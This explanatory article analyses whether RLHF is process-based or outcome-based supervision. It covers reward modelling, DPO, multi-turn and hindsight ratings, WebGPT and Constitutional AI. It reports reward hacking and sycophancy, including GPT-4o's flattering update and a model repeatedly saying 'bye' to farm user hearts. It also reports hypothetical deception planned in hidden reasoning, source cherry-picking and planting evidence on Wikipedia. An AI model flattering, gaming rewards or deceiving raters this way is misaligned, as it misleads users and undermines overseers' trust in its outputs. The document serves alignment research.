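In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. In the standard version, a rater judges each response as a whole. Researchers who see the response as the final result of the model's reasoning call this outcome-based. Those who see it as one action have grounds to call it process-based, because the rater judges it without waiting to see its effects.

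### From comparisons to a reward

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the usual three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, which people have typically written.
2. Raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices.
3. The model responds to further prompts, the reward model scores each response, and RL makes high-scoring responses more likely.

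According to the *Training Overview* chapter of Lambert's textbook, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that made this recipe standard, on about 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

A rater's choice says which response is better but not by how much. Developers turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

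P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has a pair of solutions that can serve as an example. The number of apps on Jessica's phone is divisible by 5, and with ten more she would still have fewer than 50. What is the most she could have? Both solutions answer 35. One correctly works out that the number must be below 40 and takes the largest multiple of 5 that fits. The other wrongly allows 40, notices that this is too many, and subtracts 5. Suppose the reward model gives the sound solution 1.5 and the flawed one 0.5:

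P(sound over flawed) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

The training loss is −log P for whichever solution the rater chose, which is 0.31 for the sound solution and 1.31 for the other. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability because only the gap between them matters, so a score is not a grade on a fixed scale.

The reward model learns from pairs but scores one response at a time during RL. It reads the prompt and the whole response, then produces a single number from its internal state at the last token. Training maximizes that number minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

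R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives y, π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made the sound solution e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

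Ahmadian and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the model's text becomes less coherent. The reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing too hard for its scores can make the trained model worse by people's own standards.

### The same comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same comparisons but does not need a separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* derives it from the penalized reward above. The probabilities that maximize that reward are

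π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and the Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on the raters' choices. Suppose the preferred response has become e⁴ times as probable as it was before training, and the rejected one e⁶ times less probable. With β at 0.1, the gap between the implied scores is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the predicted probability that a rater chooses the preferred response is again 0.73.

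In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs and doesn't generate new responses, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count it as RL. For each pair, DPO still learns only which whole response was preferred, with no feedback on individual lines, so it falls in the same place as standard RLHF between process-based and outcome-based supervision.

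A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) pointed out that some people use "RLHF" only for RL against a reward model, while others use it for any RL method whose reward comes from human reviewers. The commenter's broader sense covered text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that reviewers rated highest. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RL against a reward model. In both cases, reviewers rated complete outputs.

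### The case for calling it outcome-based

*Foundations of Large Language Models* uses Uesato and colleagues' two categories. It places ordinary RLHF in the outcome-based category, which it calls "a standard method for learning from human feedback".

Several 2026 papers on reasoning and agents take the same view. Palandye and colleagues write that most RL approaches to reasoning, "including RLHF", rely solely on outcome-level rewards, which give the model no guidance about its reasoning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) says that outcome reward models drove early work on learning from preferences, and that they reward results "regardless of their process". Besta and colleagues call a reward model outcome-based if it gives one score to a completed sequence. *Process Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, doesn't mention RLHF, but RLHF fits its definition of outcome-based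 oversight, in which developers train the model end to end and provide a training signal only for its final output.

One reason to call RLHF outcome-based is that a single score for a whole response doesn't show where the mistakes are. Training reinforces any bad lines in a well-rated response along with the good ones, as it does when only the final answer is checked.

There is a practical reason to give rewards only at the end of a text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* argues that language tasks are poorly suited to frequent, meaningful intermediate rewards, because people often can't tell how good a choice was until they see it in the full text. For example, an essay's opening concession might look like a weakness until the third paragraph answers it.

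Some of the case against outcome-based rewards applies to answer checking rather than to RLHF. The textbook says that outcome-based approaches treat both of the Jessica solutions as correct, which is true of a program that compares each answer with 35. But a rater who reads the two solutions can prefer the sound one, and the textbook lists clarity, relevance and accuracy among the things raters might consider. The reward model can then learn to score sound working above flawed working, even though the rater's choice doesn't show which line decided it.

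For this reason, Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models from preference reward models in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of his textbook. He defines an outcome reward model as one that learns to predict whether an answer is correct, and usually makes that prediction at every token. A preference reward model learns which text people like and gives the whole text one score. Lambert acknowledges that researchers have used "outcome reward model" in several ways.

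"Outcome-based" can therefore mean that the score comes at the end, or that it doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. Standard RLHF is outcome-based in the first sense. Whether it is also outcome-based in the second sense depends on whether raters can see the reasoning and care about it. DeepSeek, for example, hid the reasoning from its helpfulness reward model.

### The case for calling it process-based

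In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, describes its basic strategy as having people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then training the model to produce actions that they rate highly. In this account, the response is an action rather than a result, and raters judge it by predicting its consequences. For example, someone rating a reply about back pain decides whether the advice seems good without waiting to find out whether the patient recovers.

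The structure of standard RLHF also keeps later events out of the reward. As Lambert explains, prompts come from a dataset, and the model's response doesn't determine the next prompt. Each episode is one prompt and one response. If the reply about back pain persuades the reader to come back every day, the extra visits don't increase the reward.

When people asked whether MONA was just RLHF, the MONA researchers replied that the two are similar, since people typically rate individual chatbot responses and training raises those ratings. In their gridworld, they could vary how many steps ahead training optimized, and they wrote that the fully myopic end "is approximately RLHF". For safety, they preferred the RLHF approach to RL over a whole sequence of actions. Unlike RLHF, MONA can also use rewards from the environment over a limited horizon.

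They were comparing the methods rather than assigning a label, but by their test of consequences, RLHF on single responses is process-based.

That test can't distinguish a rater's approval from an automatic answer check on a mathematics problem solved in one response. Anyone who calls RLHF process-based on these grounds alone must therefore also call that kind of RLVR process-based.

### Two formal models of the same training

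The disagreement has a counterpart in the mathematics of RL, where researchers describe RLHF with two different models.

In the token-level model, as defined in *From r to Q∗* (2024), the state is all the text so far, each action is a token from the vocabulary, and a response is a trajectory that ends with a special end-of-text token. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) sets every reward before the last token to zero. A 300-token response is then 300 actions with a single score at the end, which looks like outcome-based supervision.

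In the whole-response model, the entire response is one action. RL researchers call this a contextual bandit: the learner sees a situation, takes one action, and receives one reward, which ends the round. The supervision looks process-based because every action gets its own score, which doesn't depend on any later action. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes most classical RLHF methods, as well as DPO, as using this model.

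The whole-response model predates chatbots. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces it to machine translation systems that learned from users' feedback and treated a full translated sentence as a single action. The paper avoids calling a finished response a "trajectory" to prevent confusion with the term's usual meaning in RL. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) uses both models within a few paragraphs, first defining the actions as tokens, then calling the full sequence the action and the problem a contextual bandit.

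Researchers can switch so easily because, in the simplest case, both models give the same update:

1. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so log π(y | x) is the sum of log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) over all its tokens.
2. In the whole-response model, the update follows R·∇log π(y | x), where R is the response's reward. This is the same as multiplying the gradient for every token by R and adding the results.
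3. In the token-level model, the gradient for each token is multiplied by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards.
4. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, that sum is R for every token, and the two updates are identical.

The penalty for drifting doesn't change this on average. The token-level model can apply the penalty to each token separately and, when updating on a token, leave out the penalties for earlier tokens. Those penalties don't depend on the current token, so they contribute nothing to the expected update.

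Discounting would make the two models differ. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a 300-token response would get only about 5% of the final reward. Lambert says RLHF implementations usually set γ to 1 so that the algorithm treats all tokens as part of the same action.

This also explains how one score can train a long response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* says such sparse rewards work well in RLHF because the final reward reaches every position, which gives each token feedback even though no rater has judged the tokens separately. The sparse reward thus becomes dense supervision.

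### Which model suits RLHF better?

Ahmadian and colleagues make the main argument for the whole-response model. They point out that only complete responses get a real reward, so it is simpler and more appropriate to treat each one as a single action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the learner doesn't have to explore how its environment behaves, because adding a token to a text has a completely predictable result.

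Their target is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that much early RLHF work used. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Ignoring the drift penalty, suppose the critic predicts 1.0 before the response begins and 1.6 halfway through, and the actual score is 1.5. In the simplest version, the first half gets credit of +0.6 and the second half −0.1. Both numbers come from predictions of the score for the whole response, so, as with the success rates in mathematics, more detailed credit doesn't mean that anyone has judged the steps on their merits.

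When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters using PPO, the algorithm achieved lower rewards the more it relied on the critic's predictions instead of the actual final reward. Across several models and datasets, a simpler algorithm beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, which measures how often an evaluator prefers a model's responses. Treating the full response as one action simplified the RL stage and preserved performance. The researchers attribute these results to the pretrained model already concentrating its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes training less noisy than in the settings PPO was designed for.

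*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for the token-level model on the grounds that a contextual bandit, which chooses from a distribution over complete sentences, "does not capture the autoregressive nature of LLMs", which write one token at a time. The token-level model also allows a separate reward for each token. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward function learned at this level can favour choices that often appear in preferred responses, without putting all the reward at the end. Besta and colleagues defend PPO's critic, saying it makes updates more stable and assigns credit to tokens more faithfully than methods without one.

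Raters, however, do not judge individual tokens. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that the token-level version of DPO has an optimal solution in theory, but that this solution is hard to reach in practice because the labels record only which of two sequences raters preferred. Any token rewards that developers derive from those labels are estimates of how much each token contributed to that preference.

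Both sides are mostly arguing about what makes training efficient and effective. Ahmadian and colleagues' results are a good reason to use a simpler algorithm, but they can't show whether RLHF is process-based, because a faster or more stable update doesn't change what the raters judged.

### What the two sides agree and disagree about

The four questions show how little separates the two descriptions of standard RLHF.

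| | Each token is an action | The whole response is an action |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score? | The finished response | The finished response |
| Does the score depend on what happened after the action? | Yes, on the tokens that came later | No, the rater judges the response before it has effects |
| How far back does credit go? | From the last token to the first | Nowhere beyond the response |
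| What did the evaluator see? | The response, with any reasoning the developers chose to show | The same |
| Place | Outcome-based | Process-based |

Both sides can agree that raters see finished text, that each response gets one score, that training applies this score to every token, and that nothing after the response affects the reward. They disagree about whether the response is the result of a process or a step in one, and no experiment on RLHF would settle that question.

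Whether a researcher calls RLHF outcome-based or process-based tends to depend on what they are worried about. Someone studying mathematical reasoning wants to know whether training can reward a bad argument with a good conclusion. They treat each line of the argument as a step, and RLHF looks outcome-based to them because it offers little protection against this problem. Someone worried about an AI that manipulates people over weeks to get a better result treats each of the AI's actions as a step. To them, RLHF on single responses looks process-based because it removes the reward for such a plan.

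Ought's definition gives a third reading. RLHF on long responses adjusts the whole network to raise one overall score, which puts it near the outcome-based end of Ought's spectrum. But if each response completes a small sub-task, such as deciding whether a medical paper reports a randomized trial, Ought would count human feedback on the responses as process-based, even if the training algorithm were the same.

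Whether RLHF is myopic also depends on the choice of unit, which is why descriptions of it appear to contradict each other. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant complained that RLHF had removed "a very valuable property called myopia" from language models, whereas the MONA researchers treat RLHF as an example of myopic training. Another participant in the discussion explained that a model trained only to predict text is myopic because it has no incentive to choose a wrong token now to make a later prediction easier. RLHF does create that kind of incentive within a response, since an opening sentence can be rewarded for setting up an ending that raters like, so it is far-sighted if the unit is a token. It creates no such incentive between responses, so it is myopic if the unit is a response.

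Christiano doubted that the loss of myopia mattered much for the first participant's concern that a model might behave well only to deceive its overseers. He thought models trained to predict text were no more myopic, in the sense relevant to deception, than models trained with RLHF. Another participant argued that text prediction could itself teach a model to plan ahead, since the people who wrote the text were often doing so.

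A writer can avoid the dispute by describing RLHF as training that uses one foresight judgement per response, spreads it over all the response's tokens, and passes no credit between responses. The writer should also state whether the raters saw the model's reasoning.

### Flattery pays under either description

Raters reward what looks good to them, and calling RLHF outcome-based or process-based doesn't indicate how often they are right. Suppose a prompt contains a business plan and asks for an honest opinion. One response points out that the business will run out of money in six months, while another praises the idea and doesn't mention the problem. A rater who doesn't check the figures may prefer the praise.

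The formula behind DPO shows how training would act on that preference. Suppose these are the only two responses, the starting model writes the flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the candid one. In the optimal model, the odds of flattery are e^(1/β) times their starting value. With β at 0.5, flattery rises from 10% to about 45% of responses. With β at 0.2, a weaker penalty, it rises to about 94%. Counting each token or the whole response as an action gives the same result, because the calculation uses only the scores and the starting probabilities.

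A model can flatter within a single response, so limiting credit to that response doesn't prevent flattery. Farquhar and colleagues treat this kind of single-step reward hacking as a separate problem that is easier to address.

Beyond flattery, Christiano is concerned that RLHF produces models that avoid things that look bad, while some things "look fine but are actually bad". He lists the difficulty of evaluating consequences among the main reasons simple versions of RLHF might fail, and thinks models trained this way will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly. He suggests improving the feedback, possibly by combining human and AI work, and training on examples designed to expose failures.

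This reasoning shows that RLHF can reward flattery, but it doesn't show how much of a model's flattery comes from RLHF. Participants in the same discussion brought up an Anthropic study that found sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, along with other worrying behaviour. One stressed that large pretrained models behaved similarly without any RLHF. Another guessed that larger models are better at inferring what the other person thinks. Text written by people also contains plenty of flattery for models to imitate.

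More detailed supervision wouldn't necessarily help. If raters scored the response about the business plan sentence by sentence, they might give each compliment a high score, even though the training would then be process-based by DeepMind's definition as well. Waiting to see whether the business survived would expose the bad advice, but that could take years, and the assistant would then be rewarded for anything that made the business appear to succeed.

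## Changes to an RLHF setup that alter its place

Standard RLHF uses one foresight judgement per response and passes no credit between responses. Developers can move it towards the outcome-based end by changing when the rating comes, what the rater sees, or what the model does before it responds. The table treats each response as an action and shows which of the four answers each change affects.

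| Change | Answers that change | Resulting place |
|---|---|---|
| One rating for a whole conversation | All four | Outcome-based for each reply |
| Web searches before the answer | Consequences, credit and what the evaluator saw | Outcome-based for each search |
| Reasoning hidden from the rater | What the evaluator saw | Process-based for the response, outcome-based for each line of reasoning |
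| Ratings from users | What the evaluator knew, and consequences if the rating comes late | Unchanged if users rate at once |
| Simulated consequences shown to the rater | Consequences and what the evaluator saw | Outcome-based |

### One rating for a whole conversation

If a rater reads an entire conversation and gives it one score, the score for an early reply depends on how the user reacted and what the model wrote next, so even the first reply gets credit or blame for the last one. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, each message from the user ends a step, so the conversation can't be treated as one long step to avoid this. The rating is still a foresight judgement of anything that happens after the conversation.

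*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters often can't judge a reply without seeing what follows. A chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask for details than to answer directly, but a rater can't tell how useful the question was until the user replies. In another example, a seller's high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but is part of a strategy for getting a better final price. But rewarding the final price would also reinforce misleading the buyer if that raised the price.

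The researchers tested their argument on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explained a topic to a student model. They compared three kinds of feedback, with language models in place of human raters:

- The evaluator compares two possible replies by judging their likely effect on the rest of the lesson.
- The software continues the lesson from each reply, and the evaluator compares the finished lessons. Only the reply gets credit.
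- The evaluator compares two whole lessons, and training passes credit back to every reply.

All three teachers were trained with RL against a reward model. The one trained on whole lessons won about 60% of comparisons against the one trained on predicted effects, and 59% against the one trained on continuations. The latter two performed almost equally well. Seeing a simulated future therefore made little difference here unless earlier parts of the lesson could also get credit for later results. The researchers suggest that scores from continuations become inaccurate as the teacher's behaviour changes during training.

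The size of the advantage depended on the judge and the model. When judged by Gemini Ultra, which had also labelled the training data, whole-lesson training beat training on predicted effects 55% of the time for a teacher with 770 million parameters and 82% of the time for one with 3 billion. These figures measure a language model's judgements of the teachers, not how much anyone learnt.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant for longer tasks. It scores a reply by simulating conversations that continue from it and averaging their scores, which count success at the task, engagement and the amount of text. A model trained this way might ask what tone the user wants before it drafts a conclusion. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with AI help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Every reply gets its own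 score, but that score is based on what happens after the reply.

When users' reactions affect the reward, the result of training also depends on how realistic those reactions are. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and a reward at the end of each conversation. They then tested the assistants with 283 people. The assistant trained with a language model instructed to play a user won only 51% of comparisons with its original version, although its rewards had risen during training. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

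Researchers label these rewards inconsistently. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, uses "outcome-based" for methods that give a whole dialogue one reward. *EIBench* (2026) scores each reply by the change in a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the model, and calls these scores "turn-level process rewards". These rewards are frequent, but they depend on the user's reaction, so they are outcome-based by the test of consequences. A model could raise its scores by telling an upset user something comforting but false. Zhang describes a method, ITPO, that derives "implicit turn-level process rewards" from outcome signals alone.

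### Searching before answering

A model that browses the web before answering is in a similar position to one holding a conversation, except that it receives web pages instead of messages. Ought cites WebGPT, a question-answering model from OpenAI, as an example of a model that learns to search from ratings of its final answers, but WebGPT's training only partly fits that description.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting passages. The model first learnt by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations, including the searches, so this stage was process-based. Raters then compared pairs of answers and their supporting quotes, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

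In the RL version, the reward model scored the answer at the end, and training applied that score to every search, as it does for search agents trained on checked answers. The answer itself had the same place as a response in standard RLHF. Most of the episodes were single-response RLHF, because each full episode was followed by 15 more in which the model only wrote an answer from the passages it had already collected. This roughly halved the number of samples needed.

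The best model used no RL. The imitation model answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the best answer. Raters preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. Picking an answer doesn't change the model's weights, so the ratings never reinforced a search in this version, and Ought's description fits the RL version better.

Training a model's searches on ratings of its answer creates two problems. Raters see the passages that the model quotes but not the ones it passes over, and Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages models to cherry-pick convincing sources. They also say that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer, and that RL would probably reinforce this if the model stumbled on it. They considered this risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send search queries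 and follow existing links. MONA would stop the answer's rating from rewarding the edit.

Some later search agents combine process-based and outcome-based credit. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which gives an early turn its own reward, for example for the quality of a search, plus part of the reward for the final answer.

### Reasoning that the rater doesn't see

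Developers of a reasoning model may show raters only its final response, as DeepSeek did with its helpfulness reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, only the answer to the fourth question changes. Farquhar and colleagues' definition treats the reasoning and the response as one step, and the rater still makes a foresight judgement. But if each line of reasoning counts as a step, the training is outcome-based, just as it is when the reward comes from checking the final answer.

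Suppose a model writes 1,800 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token response. The rater reads only the response, but training applies the score to both. If the model notes in its reasoning that the customer probably won't check a claim, and then makes that claim persuasively in the response, a high rating reinforces both the reasoning and the claim. Raters who saw the reasoning could penalize this, but their ratings might also reward reasoning written to please them.

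WebGPT's raters also saw only part of the model's work, but the model's searches brought back new information, which reasoning alone doesn't do. A model can plan a deception in hidden reasoning, but it has to take an action to plant evidence on a website.

### Ratings from users

Replacing paid raters with a model's users doesn't necessarily change where the training falls. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading a response makes a foresight judgement of it, just as a paid rater does. The user knows more about what they wanted, but may know less about whether the response is accurate. If the user tries the advice before rating it, the click becomes a hindsight judgement. A developer who records only the click can't tell which kind of judgement the user made.

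On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model had become much more sycophantic. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions a user who told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet". The model validated the claim instead of questioning it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Because the update combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the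 ratings.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they are a weak check on a model that has just been trained on the same kind of rating.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This would move the training towards outcome-based supervision. It might discourage flattery that users later regret, but it would also reward anything else that keeps users satisfied, including nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, as Uesato and colleagues feared.

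Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of a user signal at Meta more directly. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, as users do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They then trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on this prediction and compared them in live use.

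| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A model can exploit this by saying goodbye, which, like flattery, takes only one reply. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

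The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. It also listed users returning to the chatbot the next day as a possible signal. Training directly on those returns would make the reward depend on consequences. In the training the team actually did, later activity was used only to choose which immediate signal to reward.

### Ratings after the consequences

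The timing of a rating can reverse what training reinforces. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant for a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. If the assistant promises the refund, the customer rates the reply 8 out of 10 at once, but 2 a week later, when no money has arrived. If the assistant refuses and offers a free repair, the customer rates the reply 6 at once and 7 after the repair. The table compares each rating with the average for the two replies.

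| | Promises a refund | Says no, offers a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight: rated at once | 8 (+1) | 6 (−1) |
| Hindsight: rated a week later | 2 (−2.5) | 7 (+2.5) |

Training on the immediate ratings reinforces the false promise, while training on the later ratings reinforces the honest reply. A developer could also combine the two, giving the later rating weight w and the immediate one 1 − w. The promise then scores 8 − 6w and the honest reply 6 + w, so the honest reply scores higher once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Foresight fails here because the customer lacked information; a rater who knew the shop's rules could have preferred the honest reply from the start.

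Collecting later ratings is slow and exposes real customers to bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate the consequences. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main task, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. Training data comes from the following procedure:

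1. A language model plays the shopper, talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's need.
3. The language model compares two such interactions and chooses the better one.

For the RLHF comparison, the model makes its choice without step 2. Each version trained on 10,000 comparisons, none of which came from people.

Liang and colleagues explain why hindsight ratings should help by comparing two averages. A foresight rating reflects the average benefit over the outcomes the user expects after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise it with false claims. A hindsight rating reflects the average benefit over the outcomes that a simulator predicts. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, false claims can't change how it models the products. The researchers argue that this holds even when the simulator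 is inaccurate. The simulator's errors could still distort training, however. If it overrates one brand, training will favour replies that steer shoppers towards that brand.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people, who chose questions from a menu and read replies the models had written in advance. They measured each person's benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

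| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two models about equally until they learnt whether their purchases met their needs. In one example, no product had 8K resolution, but the RLHF model said that two did, while the RLHS model said that none did. The study is good evidence that hindsight can reduce misleading advice in a short interaction, though it covered only ten shopping scenarios, in which a table of product features determined whether the advice was good.

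There is less evidence from real consequences. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations soon afterwards and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. The two-week study collected follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When people changed their rating of how trustworthy a conversation was, they mostly lowered it. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, and eight people are too few to show how common such changes are.

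### When hindsight helps and when it adds risk

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step hack that they say MONA can't fix. They worry that hindsight also rewards multi-step plans that influence the result in ways the evaluator may not understand. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it safer to use foresight judgements and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving evaluators better tools.

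The same problem can arise in the refund example if the assistant can send messages during the week. Suppose it refuses the refund, offers the repair and signs the customer up for daily updates, which falsely claim that most customers in this position get nothing. The customer feels lucky and gives a rating of 9, so this plan scores higher in hindsight than the honest reply, which got a 7. If a supervisor instead approved each action in advance, and credit stayed with that action, signing the customer up would earn no credit from the later lies. But a supervisor who missed a lie might still reward the message that contained it.

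Keeping credit within one action isn't enough to prevent hacking if the action's score comes from a simulated future. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, hacking returned this way when an agent used the tone of a summary to hint at a loan applicant's nationality to the model making the decision. A chatbot trained with RLHS could have a similar influence, since the simulated shopper reads its replies and acts on them. But influence over a decision does much less harm when the measure of success is sound, as in the shopping task, which rewards a purchase that meets the shopper's need. The loan task rewarded the use of nationality, which its designers didn't want.

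The case for hindsight is therefore strongest when interactions are short, the evaluator is easy to mislead, and the result is a fact the model can't alter, such as a television's resolution. The case for foresight is stronger when a model takes many actions, can contact the person who will rate it, or can raise its score without helping anyone. Farquhar and colleagues' warning was about much more capable systems, so it was not a reason to reject RLHS for a simple shopping chatbot in 2025.

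Developers can also learn from results without using them as rewards. If complaints show that the shop's assistant promises refunds the shop won't pay, the shop can add its refund rules to the raters' instructions. Raters can then give a false promise a low score when they read it, and the reward still doesn't depend on how the customer feels a week later.

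## Constitutional self-critique and AI feedback

If a shop adds its refund rules to the raters' instructions, people must still apply them to every reply they rate. Developers can use a language model for this instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did so at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, using short written principles they called a constitution. In the self-critique phase, a model learns to imitate revised responses. This is process-based, although the critique itself is never a training target. In the AI feedback phase, a model compares responses, and the training falls in the same place as RLHF between process-based and outcome-based supervision.

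### From a first response to a revision

The self-critique phase starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. Suppose a tenant whose landlord is keeping their deposit asks the model to write a message threatening to reveal the landlord's affair.

1. The model does as asked and writes the threat.
2. The software adds an instruction based on one of the principles, such as to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the response. The model writes that the message is blackmail and could get the tenant arrested.
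3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model now explains that the threat would be blackmail, and drafts a firm letter asking for the deposit within 14 days.
4. The software joins the tenant's request to the rewritten response, leaving out the threat and the critique.

Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the roughly 730,000 revisions from all four rounds, along with about 270,000 ordinary helpful responses. The model learnt to produce a revised response directly from a request.

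If the response is treated as the action, training on the revisions is the same kind of supervision as imitating human demonstrations, except that a model wrote the text. Every token of the revision has its own target, and nobody selected the revisions based on their consequences. But someone who sees the critique as the process and the revision as its result would say that the model is trained to imitate only the result, since the critique shaped the data but was not itself a training target.

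The model still trains on any reasoning that the revision repeats. The tenant's revised reply explains that the threat would be blackmail, so that explanation is part of the training target. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests, because their earlier models had often given evasive answers.

The researchers also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking for revisions without them. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first responses. In the tenant's case, the critique might wrongly add that asking for the deposit is harassment, and the final letter could still be fine. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's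 reasoning more transparent, but that benefit is doubtful when the critique is wrong and the revision is still good.

### AI feedback in place of raters

In the AI feedback phase, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives both, along with a principle such as choosing the less harmful one, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response fits the principle better. If it gives response A a probability of 0.8, then 0.8 becomes the label for the pair. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and used it for RL. From that point on, they say, the procedure is "exactly the same as RLHF".

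The four questions have the same answers as for RLHF, because replacing the human rater with a model changes the source of the judgements and the errors in them, but not what is being judged. The phase is process-based if the whole response counts as an action, and outcome-based if each token does.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model significantly less harmful than models trained with RLHF. When training went on too long, however, the model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the evaluator's principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve. Developers can edit such instructions more quickly than they can collect new ratings.

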